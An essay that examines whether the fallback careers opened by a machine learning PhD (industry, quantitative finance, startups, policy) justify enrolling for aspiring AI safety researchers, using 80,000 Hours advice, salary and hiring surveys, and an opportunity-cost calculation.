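# The fallback careers of a machine learning PhD as a reason for aspiring AI safety researchers to enroll

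## What 80,000 Hours argues

A PhD in machine learning (ML PhD) is a research doctorate in the part of computer science that builds software which learns from data. In the United States it usually takes five to six years, with classes in the first two. In Britain it takes about four years, all spent on research, and applicants often need a master's degree first. Some people considering the degree want to do AI safety technical research, which means finding technical ways to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously. AI companies, universities and nonprofits hire for this work, but the jobs are hard to get. People can prepare for years and then not find a job, or find one and dislike it, so it matters what other work the degree prepares them for.

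80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good, has long argued that a machine learning PhD is good for quite a lot. In *Why read this guide?*, Benjamin Todd recounts that he and Will MacAskill started the organization after a 2011 lecture they gave led five of their 30 or so listeners to change their career plans. The name is the number of hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year for 40 years. Donors fund a staff of more than 50, who publish research and a podcast, run a job board and advise people one on one. Todd says the organization has had over 10 million readers, and that more than 3,000 of them have reported changing career path because of its advice. It began with global health and now concentrates mostly on AI.

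80,000 Hours' advisers use "career capital" to mean the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improve a person's later options. "Earning to give" means taking a well-paid job in order to donate part of the income. A "backup option", or fallback, is a career a person could take up if their first plan fails. The argument about the ML PhD combines these ideas. The degree prepares people for safety research, and if that does not work out, the same career capital gets them a good job elsewhere. Economists would call this benefit option value, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known.

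### The 2017 review

The fullest statement of the argument is in 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review that Richard Batty published in June 2017. Batty gives five reasons to enroll:

1. Students learn about what may be the most important technology of the next decade.
2. They can go on to shape the development of AI, through safety research or through policy.
3. They can apply machine learning to other social problems. Batty's main example is a Johns Hopkins system that identifies patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening does.
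4. They have "high-earning back-up options".
5. The work is interesting and leaves them a lot of autonomy.

The fourth reason covers ordinary industry jobs, startups and quantitative hedge funds, and the evidence for each is thin.

For industry jobs, Batty used a table of total pay for machine learning engineers from the salary website Paysa. The median was $150,000, the 25th percentile $117,000, the 75th $192,000 and the 90th $240,000. Since these figures included people with only a bachelor's or master's degree, Batty expected people with a PhD to earn toward the higher end. This may well be right, but it is a guess, because the figures do not list PhD holders separately. Even if they do earn more, that would not show that the doctorate raised their pay, because someone able to get into a good doctoral program might have reached the same pay with a bachelor's degree and five years on the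 job.

The evidence on startups is about demand. Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and trains young companies, had just opened its first specialist track for AI, and large companies were buying AI startups mainly to get their teams. In such purchases since 2014, the median price was $2.5 million per employee, and one buyer paid $10 million per employee. Employees receive only part of that price, because investors and founders own much of a startup. The median also excludes startups that nobody bought, and the figures don't separate employees with doctorates from the rest.

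Someone in the quantitative hedge fund industry told 80,000 Hours that an ML PhD is good preparation for a high-earning job at one of these funds, which trade on mathematical models. 80,000 Hours bases its claim about the funds on this one conversation.

80,000 Hours is open about these weaknesses. It labels the whole review "based on a shallow investigation", and Batty explains that most of it comes from talking to several people with experience of the degree, including research scientists at the AI company DeepMind, doctoral students at top departments and the co-founder of a robotics startup. They can describe the PhD well but, apart from the startup founder, are a less obvious source on what happens to graduates who have to look elsewhere.

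Batty also acknowledged that salaries might fall as more people entered the field, and that jobs might shrink if the technology disappointed. Still, Batty expected earning potential to stay high for the next decade, until 2027. Current pay and hiring are nearly enough to show whether that prediction was right.

Batty argued that donating from an industry salary would probably do less good than the other uses of the degree, so 80,000 Hours suggested earning to give only "as a temporary or backup option if other paths don't work out". The high pay was meant to make the downside of a risky plan tolerable, not to be the main reason to enroll.

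In the review, Batty suggests that readers who doubt they want to be researchers skip the PhD and consider data science, software engineering, quantitative trading or starting a tech company. Oddly, these are much the same careers that serve as fallbacks for people who do the PhD.

### What changed in the later advice

80,000 Hours made the same point in an older version of its advice on becoming an AI safety researcher, which it has since replaced. It described a PhD in machine learning at a good school as the usual first step. The degree would also open up AI policy, applied AI and earning to give, it said, and it concluded that anyone who later decided against safety work would have good backups.

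This is a better argument than Batty's fourth reason alone. In 2017, policy and applied work had been separate reasons for enrolling, and here they became fallbacks too. That matters to someone who values doing good more than earning, because two of the three fallbacks now involved doing good through the work itself, not just through donations. However, 80,000 Hours gave no new evidence for the longer list, and the three people it profiled as examples of the path fit the advice rather badly. Catherine Olsson began a PhD and then went to work on safety at OpenAI. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Chris Olah had no degree.

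One reader commented that the advice might be less true than it used to be. The reader had heard this from a few people, most recently the alignment researcher Jan Leike on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and suggested saying more about the alternatives and about the opportunity cost of starting a PhD "given plausible AI timelines". Opportunity cost here is the value of the best alternative a student gives up by enrolling, including pay, experience and whatever good the student could have done in those years. Timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to transform society or do most human work. The backup argument had listed the careers a PhD opens but left out what a student gives up to get one.

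The replacement, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, first appeared in 2023 and has been updated since. It is labelled a "medium-depth investigation", a step up from Batty's, and three people with experience in the field reviewed it. Its case for the PhD is quite different. The main benefit is "probably practising setting and carrying out your own research agenda", which matters most to people who want to become research leads. A research lead proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction, while a research contributor mainly carries out research that others direct, often as an engineer. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of leads have PhDs, and the degree is practically the default for would-be leads. Would-be contributors may do better to get a job as a software or machine learning engineer. Would-be leads can also start as contributors, who sometimes become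 leads, and at some large labs the two roles have started to blur.

80,000 Hours gives readers who are weighing a PhD four things to consider: their long-term vision, the research topic, the mentorship on offer and their fit for long stretches of unsupervised work. It mentions fallback careers only in a parenthesis in its list of the field's downsides, where it concedes that safety research can be very competitive to enter but adds that people who do get in earn good pay and have "lots of backup options". It therefore credits these options to working in the field, whereas the older argument credited them to the degree and was meant to reassure people who finished a PhD but did not get into the field. In the same list, 80,000 Hours notes that people who start in technical work may be able to move into governance, which it attributes to their technical experience without mentioning a doctorate.

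80,000 Hours never withdrew the 2017 fallback argument or said it was wrong, but the organization has probably stopped relying on it. It still links to Batty's review as the more detailed treatment of ML PhDs, but calls the review "less up-to-date" in one place and "outdated" in another. It also says that timelines, the reader's other worry, should not count for much in the decision.

The newest version of the general advice, in Todd's *80,000 Hours*, a book published in May 2026 that is also available as an online guide, still includes backup options. In 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, Todd gives three criteria for comparing graduate programs: how useful the program is to the student's longer-term plans, how well the subject fits the student, and how good the backup options are if research does not work out. Todd warns that a literature PhD does not help much outside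 academia, whereas foundational, quantitative subjects have "historically kept more options open". For example, Todd says that someone who has studied mathematics can move into economics, physics, biology or machine learning, while people in those fields cannot easily move the other way. By this reasoning, machine learning offers better backup options than literature but weaker ones than mathematics.

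Another case in the same chapter bears more directly on the fallback argument. Bilal Chughtai left a cosmology PhD after one week, partly because it seemed unlikely to lead to any roles he couldn't enter more directly. He learned programming and machine learning, went through a series of fellowships and got a job at Google DeepMind studying how AI systems work on the inside. Several years after leaving cosmology, he applied for PhDs in machine learning, so his story isn't an argument against doing a PhD in general. But his objection to the first PhD is a good reason to ask whether a person could enter any given fallback career without the doctorate.

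Todd is also wary of the motive behind the argument. In 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan*, he warns that trying to "keep your options open" easily becomes an excuse for not thinking hard about what would be best, and that it leaves people with generic career capital. He recommends betting on a path and building the career capital that takes you down it fastest, "while ideally also giving you backup options", so backup options come second. To protect against failure, he recommends a Plan Z, a temporary way of paying the bills, such as living on savings, returning to a previous job or moving back in with family. Because a Plan Z takes little or no preparation, the fallback careers of an ML PhD have to offer much more than a safety net to justify five years of graduate school.

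### The argument as premises

It helps to write down what a fallback is worth to someone deciding whether to enroll. Let *p* be the chance that safety work does not pan out. Then the fallback adds roughly

*p* × (value of the best other career with the PhD − value of the best other career without it)

to the case for the degree. Suppose *p* is 40 percent and the PhD would raise a person's pay in the fallback career by $30,000 a year. The expected gain is $12,000 a year, whether the salary itself is $150,000 or $500,000. A table of high salaries does not give the difference in the brackets, and that difference is what the argument needs. The sum also depends on what the person wants from a fallback. Someone who wants security can count it in pay. Someone who wants to do good has to discount the pay heavily, on 80,000 Hours' own view that donations from an industry job are the weaker use of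 the degree.

The argument then comes down to four premises, each of which could turn out false while the others hold.

1. **The fallbacks are good.** Industry research and engineering, startups, quantitative finance, AI policy and applied AI have to be hiring, and on terms that would make them an acceptable second choice. Batty's figures are from 2017 and cannot show this for 2026.
2. **The PhD opens them.** A graduate must be able to get jobs, or pay, that the same person could not have got with a bachelor's or master's degree and the same number of years in work.
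3. **The cost is worth it.** Everyone who enrolls pays the opportunity cost, and only those whose safety plans fail collect the fallback. For most people other benefits of the degree, such as the practice in running a research agenda, will have to carry part of that cost.
4. **The fallbacks will still exist at graduation.** A student who starts an American program in the fall of 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. Todd warns in 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* that long training has become riskier as AI changes the job market, though his example is eight years of medical school, and he expects the judgment to pick good research problems to gain value. When Qureshi interviewed him for the organization's podcast in May 2026, he laid out three scenarios, which ran from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. In the first of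 them, a student who enrolls in 2027 would still be in graduate school when it happened.

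## What the fallback careers offer now

Batty's forecast that people with an ML PhD would go on earning well until 2027 has held up so far. The best evidence on pay comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency that surveys people as they finish their doctorates. Its data cover computing as a whole, in which AI and machine learning are the largest specialties. The table's shares come from NCSES's *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* and its salaries from NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. Both cover people who finished a computing doctorate in 2024 and had a definite job in the United States, excluding postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts, usually at universities).

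| Sector | Share of jobs | Median basic salary |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, including self-employment | 65.4% | $180,000 |
| Academia | 27.6% | $100,000 |
| Nonprofits | 3.1% | $140,000 |
| Government | 2.5% | $135,000 |

These figures cover only people with doctorates, unlike the 2017 salary table. They count only basic salary, not bonuses or company shares. In NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*, computing has the highest industry median of any field, above mathematics and statistics at $150,000 and engineering at $125,000. Employers pay new computing PhDs more than new mathematics PhDs, though Todd may be right that mathematics leaves people freer to change subject.

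Median salaries include only people who have jobs. In NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, 56.5 percent of the 2,256 people who reported their plans in 2024 had a definite job, 19.6 percent had a postdoc and 22 percent were still looking. Of the definite jobs, 63 percent were in industry, so only about 36 percent of these graduates had an industry job lined up when they finished.

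Most of the people still looking probably found something soon afterwards. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* is the PhD chapter of the 2025 Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. Among people with new US doctorates whose outcomes the departments knew, 11 of 1,515 were unemployed, or 0.7 percent. The departments did not know what had become of another 578, and they are more likely to hear from graduates who have found jobs than from those still looking. The true rate is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher before the degree looked like a risky way to find work.

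### Industry research and engineering

Industry jobs range from publishing research to building and maintaining the machine learning systems in ordinary products. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, and 31.59 percent went to academia.

The report describes the trend inconsistently. One of its headline findings is that industry's share "has stayed flat" since 2022, but the text of the same chapter describes a fall from a peak of 77 percent to 65 percent. According to the counts behind the chart, industry took 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. The number of industry hires therefore stayed flat, and the share fell by 12 points because there were more graduates. The 65 percent figure is slightly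 higher than 62.75 percent because it leaves out people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation, about 17 of them in 2024.

Stanford HAI takes the shift as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. But companies may have stopped adding places while universities turned out more graduates, some of whom took academic jobs because they couldn't get industry ones. That would be worse for anyone counting on a fallback. The counts fit both explanations. However, NCSES found that postdocs' share of definite commitments in computing rose by 6 to 8 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, and the median computing postdoc pays $70,000. Some people take postdocs because they want to become professors, but such a large rise in one year looks more like a shortage of better offers.

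If there was a shortage, it seems to have eased. The Computing Research Association tracks 63 departments that answered its survey every year. Among their graduates with known outcomes, the share going to industry fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then recovered to 61.4 percent in 2025. The same departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16 percent more than the year before, so unless the number of unknown outcomes changed a lot, companies hired roughly 30 percent more of these graduates than in 2024. The association reports destinations only for computing as a whole, so it's unclear how far AI PhDs shared in the recovery, though as the largest group they probably had some part in it.

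A student who enrolls in 2027 should also face less competition from other new PhDs on graduating. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 percent in 2025, which will mean fewer graduates in the early 2030s. Competition has grown at the master's level, however. The number of people finishing master's degrees in AI software fields rose by 82 percent between 2022 and 2024, though master's enrollment in computer science has since dropped by about a quarter.

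None of these figures separates ordinary industry jobs from research jobs at frontier labs, the few companies that build the most advanced AI models, though the pay is very different. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes a Northwestern professor as saying that PhDs in corporate research can earn up to five times an average professor's $155,000, or about $775,000. The head of computer science at the University of Chicago described a student with no work experience who dropped out of the PhD to take a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These are stories that professors told about their best students. The seven- and eight-figure offers that made headlines in 2025 were for highly experienced researchers.

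A research job at a frontier lab is also hard to count as a fallback. Some of these labs hire safety researchers too, and they look for much the same abilities in both roles. People whose research was not strong enough for a safety job will probably not get a frontier research job either. People who were good enough but no longer want to do safety work might get one, but if they enrolled because they were worried about AI, they may not want to help build it. For most people the realistic fallback is the ordinary job, which is still a very good second choice, with a base salary of around $180,000.

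### Quantitative finance

Quantitative researchers at hedge funds and trading firms look for patterns in market data and build the models their employers use to trade. Sternlicht reports that total pay in these jobs can reach $1 million or more for people straight out of a PhD. The article gives no source for this figure, which is for the high end of the pay range and doesn't show what a typical new hire earns.

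Pay figures from one master's program suggest that the best offer in a year is a poor guide to the usual one. eFinancialCareers, a website for finance jobs, published the figures for a graduating class in computational finance at Carnegie Mellon University. The highest package was $550,000, made up of a $200,000 salary, a $100,000 signing bonus and $250,000 in performance bonuses. The median was about $194,000. More than half of the class went into quantitative research or development, and the most popular employers were banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Hedge funds tend to pay more than banks, and these graduates had no doctorates, so the figures don't rule out a million-dollar package for a PhD at a hedge fund.

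NCSES's salary data cannot settle the matter either, because they leave out bonuses. The Carnegie Mellon graduate with the $550,000 package had a base salary only $20,000 above the median for new computing PhDs in industry. Dozens of people with similar packages could be in the survey without moving its median much.

Neither Sternlicht nor eFinancialCareers counts the hedge fund jobs. There are almost certainly few, since hedge funds employ far fewer people than technology companies do, and mathematicians, physicists and statisticians compete for them too. The chance of getting one matters a great deal to someone who plans to earn to give. Ignoring tax, a person who lives on $100,000 a year could donate $80,000 from a $180,000 salary and $900,000 from a $1 million one. A one in ten chance of the $1 million salary would yield higher expected donations than a certain $180,000 salary, but a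 one in a hundred chance would yield much lower ones. Without a count, we can't tell which chance is more realistic, so it is safer to plan on an ordinary industry job than on a hedge fund job.

### Startups

People with an ML PhD can join a startup or found one. Employees receive a salary and some shares, and surveys mostly count them under industry. The 2017 review's median price of $2.5 million per employee ($2.4 million in the supporting footnote) is even weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from only 11 deals. The $10 million deal that 80,000 Hours mentioned was Twitter's purchase of Magic Pony, a British image search company with 14 people.

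The median covers only successes, so it cannot give the chance of success, and neither could a newer figure of the same kind. One recent success is Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026. Its founders became extremely rich, but a student can learn almost nothing about their own chances from that.

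The Taulbee figures give a rough idea of how many new PhDs start companies, but not of what happens to those who do. In 2025, 37 of the 1,515 people with known outcomes, or 2.4 percent, were self-employed or in the "other" category. This group will include people who did not start companies, and some founders may be counted under industry instead, but founding a company straight after the PhD is clearly uncommon. It is also an odd fallback, since it is at least as likely to fail as a career in safety research. A job at someone else's startup is a more sensible fallback, as long as the salary is acceptable even if the shares end up worthless.

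### Policy and applied work

The other backups in 80,000 Hours' older advice were AI policy and applied AI. People in AI policy advise governments, companies and nonprofits on how to manage the technology, or carry out the policies themselves. Few new AI PhDs go straight into government. Stanford HAI counted 9 who did so in 2024, or 2 percent, up from 0.7 percent in 2021. Not all of these jobs will have been in policy, because governments also hire AI specialists for defense and scientific research. The count also leaves out policy jobs at nonprofits and think tanks.

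The numbers may be small because few people with a computing PhD apply, so they don't prove that the jobs are hard to get. The pay is good by most standards, with medians of $135,000 in government and $140,000 at nonprofits. But these figures can't be used to estimate a typical graduate's chances of getting one of these jobs.

Applied work is even harder to measure, because the surveys sort people by employer rather than purpose. Someone who builds a system to detect sepsis might work for a hospital, a university or a company. There are plenty of well-paid applied machine learning jobs, but they are a fallback for an altruist only if enough of them do a lot of good.

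### A fall in demand for AI skills

All these fallbacks depend at least partly on demand for AI skills, and in the autumn of 2026 investors became much less sure about the AI business. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early November the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent peak. Voters in the midterm elections had just backed limits on data centers. Two weeks later, in the week of Anthropic's debut, the Nasdaq lost 10 percent. NPR reported that investors feared a bubble could be bursting.

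Falling share prices affect jobs indirectly, by making it harder for companies to raise money. Companies that cannot raise money hire fewer people. This would probably affect startups first.

The latest hiring figures predate the worst of the falls and were already mixed. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which used data on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and the job changes of 124 million people, found that technology jobs were growing fast, but mostly outside software, and that demand for engineers had stalled. This weakens the ordinary industry fallback, which is often an engineering job. The market has been worse for new graduates. The Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) described their difficulty finding work, especially in software development, where AI now does much of the work. International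 Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reported the bank's view that AI is weakening hiring, particularly of younger workers, and that slower investment could limit the technology's boost to the economy.

People with AI skills have done better than the rest. In Australia, job ads that mentioned such skills rose by 72.6 percent in the year to October 2026, while all job ads fell by 6.4 percent, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. But an ad for an accountant who can use a chatbot can also mention AI skills, so this is weak evidence about jobs for people who can do machine learning research. Sternlicht's article is more relevant because it contrasts thriving AI PhDs with struggling computer science undergraduates, but it dates from June 2025, well before the falls.

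The years 2022 to 2024 give some idea of how a mild slump affects new PhDs. Technology companies laid off many people, and industry's share of new computing PhDs fell by eight percentage points. Academia's share rose to 40.1 percent, and unemployment stayed low. So most people who missed out on industry jobs still found work, but at lower pay. They earned perhaps $100,000 at a university, or $70,000 as a postdoc, instead of $180,000. Universities might not hire as many people in a deeper slump. The departments that the Computing Research Association tracks lost tenure-track faculty at every rank in 2025, although departments expected to hire about 11.5 percent more assistant professors the next year.

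A slump could eliminate safety jobs along with the fallback jobs, because AI companies pay for many of the safety jobs and some of the donors who fund the rest made their money in technology. Multiplying the chance that safety work fails by the usual value of a fallback only works if the two are unrelated. They are close to unrelated for someone who leaves safety research because they dislike it or aren't good at it, and that person can expect something like the salaries in the table. But someone who loses a safety job in a crash would need a fallback when the fallbacks were weakest. Quantitative finance might hold up best, since trading firms don't depend on selling AI, but it probably has the fewest jobs.

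## What the PhD adds and what it costs

High pay in a fallback career counts in favor of enrolling only as far as the PhD raises it. In symbols, the fallback adds

*p* × (*F*₁ − *F*₀)

to the case for enrolling, where *F*₁ and *F*₀ are the values of the best other career with and without the PhD, and *p*, the chance that safety work does not pan out, is the same either way. People who skip the PhD do something else with those five years, so *F*₀ has to include what they would have learned and earned in that time. *Should you do a PhD*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, calls the degree "an entry level research job". Some employers require a PhD, it points out, and others require years of software development experience.

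The PhD might also change *p*. If it cut the chance of failure from 60 percent to 30 percent, that would be an excellent reason to enroll, but it would also halve what the fallback adds, because half as many graduates would need it. The fallback argument therefore matters most when the PhD does little to help someone get into safety research.

### Which fallbacks need a PhD

In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours lists high-earning backups as a reason to enroll, but also tells readers that a PhD "isn't an advantage and probably isn't worth the time cost" for industry jobs outside pure research, the most common fallback. A master's is enough for most of these jobs, even at companies like Google. 80,000 Hours makes exceptions for research positions, which it says require a PhD, and for startups that develop cutting-edge techniques, where a PhD can help. On this view, most of the backups belong to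 *F*₀ as much as to *F*₁.

Another old review, 80,000 Hours' *Data science (for skill-building & earning to give)*, makes a similar case for data science. Many entry-level roles require only an undergraduate degree, though more advanced ones often require a further degree. Data scientists can later move into software engineering, startups, academia or quantitative finance, which is why 80,000 Hours says the job has "great option value". These are nearly the same fallbacks, and a data scientist earns a salary while acquiring them.

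*Overview & Outlook*, a more recent report by the recruiting firm Burtch Works, found that the share of AI professionals with only a bachelor's degree rose from 8 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, while the share with a master's fell from 64 to 52 percent. The rest, presumably almost all PhDs, made up 28 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2026. So people with bachelor's degrees seem to have displaced people with master's degrees, while the share of PhDs barely changed. But 13 points is a very large change for a whole workforce in one year, and the firm may have sampled different people. The firm concludes that in AI, the work a person has shipped now counts for as much as the degree.

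Quantitative finance doesn't always require a PhD either, as the Carnegie Mellon master's graduates show. One third-year undergraduate who asked online for career advice was choosing between a PhD in AI safety and a guaranteed software engineering job at a trading firm. The job could allow the student to donate over $1 million within five to ten years. The PhD was less certain, because the student expected to need a gap year and more published papers to get into a program. A PhD could still lead to a better-paid research job at such a firm, but this student already had a very good fallback without one.

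The degree should help most in industry research, though people sometimes get in without it. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Yash Bhalgat (2025) recalls working at Qualcomm AI Research for two years before starting a PhD at Oxford. Jan Wehner, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who started a PhD in Germany and then quit, calls machine learning "very non-credentialist" in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. Wehner notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study how AI models work on the inside, have no graduate degrees. Their careers show that it is possible to succeed without one, but both are exceptional, so it is unclear how many others could do the same.

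Other employers care more about credentials. Bilal Chughtai (2024) argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that large organizations often can't judge technical ability without an academic signal, and that government agencies put much more weight on credentials than small startups do. Wehner agrees that a PhD adds credibility in governance and is necessary for becoming a professor. So apart from industry research, the degree helps most with getting jobs in government and universities, which pay less than industry. Those jobs are a poor fallback for someone who wants the money, but a PhD may add a good deal to the fallback of someone who would be happy in AI policy, even if it adds nothing to their pay.

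Immigration is another exception. A commenter on Chughtai's post observed that for people from abroad who are junior or have an unusual work history, studying in the United States is one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there. For them *F*₀ may be a job in a country with much lower salaries, so the PhD could make a large difference even if American employers don't care about it.

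### Pay gaps and selection

Burtch Works reports that PhDs still earn more in senior data science roles. *PhD in Data Science Salary in 2025*, from the interview-preparation company Interview Query, puts senior pay at $150,304 with a master's and $172,262 with a PhD, a gap of about $22,000.

Some of that gap probably comes from selection, because doctoral programs admit people who would have done well anyway. Suppose a program's students would each have earned $170,000 without the PhD after the same number of years in work, while the average person with a master's earns $150,000. If they earn $172,000 with the PhD, a survey will show a gap of $22,000, but the degree will have added only $2,000. Selection can also make the gap too small. People who love research may turn down better-paid jobs to do it, so the gap understates how much a PhD would raise the earnings of someone who cares more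 about pay. For students at top machine learning programs, the first effect is probably larger, since technology companies compete for the same people.

Graduates' salaries are also an imperfect predictor of what a new student will earn, because some students never graduate. Benjamin, Miloucheva and Vigezzi (2025) used linked Canadian administrative and census records to compare PhD graduates with people who stopped at a master's and people who began a PhD but didn't finish. Those who didn't finish suffered the largest earnings penalties. PhD graduates earned significantly less than their peers early on because they started work later. They eventually overtook the master's graduates, but mainly if they got academic jobs and stayed in work later in life.

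This study isn't specific to machine learning, and companies pay machine learning PhDs unusually well, so the pattern may not hold for them. Still, the premium appeared mainly in universities, which should worry anyone counting on a fallback in industry.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a student lives on $40,000 a year for five years instead of earning $150,000 a year. The PhD then costs $550,000 in lost pay. Suppose also that *p* is 60 percent. If the PhD raises pay in the fallback career by $50,000 a year, the expected gain is $30,000 a year, and recovering the lost pay takes about 18 years of work. If it raises pay by $300,000 a year, recovery takes about three years.

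These numbers are made up to show how the calculation works. The table adds versions that use the pay figures above, all with *p* at 60 percent.

| Assumption about the fallback | Lost pay during the PhD | Extra pay per year | Expected gain per year | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top research or finance job | $550,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 | 3 |
| Moderate premium | $550,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | 18 |
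| $180,000 with the PhD, $150,000 without | $550,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | 31 |
| Interview Query's senior pay gap | $550,000 | $22,000 | $13,200 | 42 |
| $180,000 with the PhD, $100,000 without | $300,000 | $80,000 | $48,000 | 6 |

The time needed to recover the income given up during a PhD depends heavily on what the person would have earned otherwise. If they earn $180,000 after the PhD, it takes six years for someone who would have earned $100,000 without it, and most of a career for someone who would have earned $150,000. People who can get into a strong program are more likely to be in the higher-earning group.

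A premium of $300,000 requires a job that pays $450,000, which means a position at a frontier lab or an excellent offer in finance. Few PhDs get such a job. If the degree raises a person's chance of getting one by ten percentage points and otherwise doesn't affect their pay, the average premium is $30,000.

Starting pay for PhDs may also be falling. According to VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*, the employers' association NACE collected responses from 150 member organizations in late 2025. The salary these employers projected for computer science PhDs fell for a second year, after a 9.2 percent drop the year before. It was still higher than the projection for engineering PhDs, which fell 7.2 percent to $117,375.

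The calculation leaves out several things, and the first two make the PhD look worse:

- **Raises.** A person who starts on $150,000 and gets 4 percent more each year will earn about $182,000 by the time the PhD graduate starts on $180,000. The premium has then disappeared.
- **Discounting.** Most people would rather have money now than later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the $50,000 premium never repays the cost, however long the career. The $300,000 premium still does so in just under four years.
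- **Tax.** This reduces the cost, because someone on $150,000 pays much more tax than a student does, but it also takes a large part of the extra pay later.
- **Pay if safety work succeeds.** If the PhD leads to a better-paid safety job, the graduate recovers some of the cost that way. If the person could have had the same job without it, they lose five years of that salary.

It also isn't fair to count the whole cost against the fallback, since the degree has other benefits. A student who thinks that learning to run a research agenda is worth $400,000 needs the fallback to cover only the other $150,000, which a $50,000 premium would do in five years. But then the main reason to enroll is the research training.

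### Costs other than pay

For someone who wants to reduce AI risk, the work they give up for a PhD may matter more than the lost pay. Doctoral students can do safety research during the degree, so the loss is the difference between that research and what they would have done elsewhere. Wehner argues in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* that this difference is often large. Wehner thinks most academic papers have no real-world effect, whereas researchers at a company can put their solutions into practice and hear about urgent problems as they arise. Academics also have less computing power and little access to the inner workings of the most advanced models.

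How much this matters depends on the research. When a reader asked whether only the largest companies could still do useful work, Wehner called access to computing power "a medium-sized deal". Academics can test an idea on a small model and hope that someone with more resources takes it up. Research on interpretability and benchmarks needs less computing power. Wehner also accepts that people doing fundamental research shouldn't expect anyone to use it immediately.

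The work experience that students miss during a PhD can also weaken the fallback. Wehner describes doctoral students who work alone, perhaps meet their supervisor once a week, and wait months or years to find out whether a project succeeded. A company or nonprofit usually offers more frequent feedback and a team to learn from. Not every employer does, and Wehner thinks a great mentor matters more than either setting. But someone who has spent five years building products will often be a better candidate for an ordinary engineering job than someone who has spent them writing papers.

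The 2017 review by 80,000 Hours lists poor mental health as the first downside of a PhD and attributes it to isolation and the difficulty of adapting to such independent work. Wehner experienced this personally, and describes students who lose months of work because someone else publishes the same result first, or whose papers reviewers repeatedly reject for bad reasons. Neither source gives a rate, and Wehner warns that the essay draws on one German program and may not apply elsewhere. Poor mental health can last beyond the degree, and someone who leaves a PhD exhausted and without a safety job is in a bad position to pursue the fallback careers it was supposed to open.

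### Earning to give and the risk of doing harm

So far *F*₁ and *F*₀ have mostly been salaries. Someone who aims to do good should count the good each fallback does, which for most industry jobs means donations.

Still ignoring tax, the person who earns $180,000 and lives on $100,000 donates $80,000 a year, enough to cover a little over half the median salary of a new computing PhD at a nonprofit. Without the PhD, they could earn $150,000 and give $50,000 a year, so the degree adds only $30,000 a year. They could also start five years earlier, and would have given $250,000 by the time they would otherwise have graduated. With the PhD, they would need more than eight years of donations to catch up. Unless the PhD leads to a much better-paid job, people who expect to end up earning to give would do better to start now.

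Working in machine learning could also do harm by making advanced AI more powerful. The undergraduate with the trading firm offer worried that AI research outside safety might do as much harm as good. The concern is strongest for research jobs at frontier labs, the fallback where a PhD also raises pay the most. For a person who holds this view, *F*₁ − *F*₀ could be large and positive in dollars but negative overall, because the PhD would make them more useful to the labs.

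Their own contribution to AI progress would be small if the lab could easily hire someone as good in their place. This is plausible for ordinary engineering jobs with many good applicants, but less so for the top research jobs, because companies pay so much for those people precisely when they think the next-best candidate is a lot worse. Trading and applied work in fields such as medicine would probably do little to advance frontier AI. Quantitative finance is therefore a better fit for earning to give than frontier research, at least for people worried about advancing AI, but some of them could get a job in it without a PhD.

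### The PhD as a fallback

Chughtai's post doesn't answer all of Wehner's objections, partly because it argues for applying to a PhD, which is a much smaller commitment than doing one. Chughtai argues that junior safety researchers without firm plans should apply, but takes no strong position on whether people with other good options should enroll. People apply around December to start the following September, so they have most of a year to look for something better and can decline the place if they find it.

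Readers disagreed about how long applying takes. Chughtai guessed several days to several weeks, depending on how many programs a person applies to and how carefully, plus fees of about $80 per program. One reader asked two chatbots, which estimated roughly 40 to 60 hours for a single school. Another, who had once applied in two weeks and received an offer, called those estimates far too high. Even the high figures are small beside the cost of the degree. Two weeks of work at $150,000 a year is worth about $6,000, and ten applications would add $800 in fees, for a total of a little over 1 percent of the $550,000 in the example. Applying is worth it for anyone with a reasonable chance of wanting the place. However, the option value comes from being able to decline an offer, and a student gives that up by enrolling.

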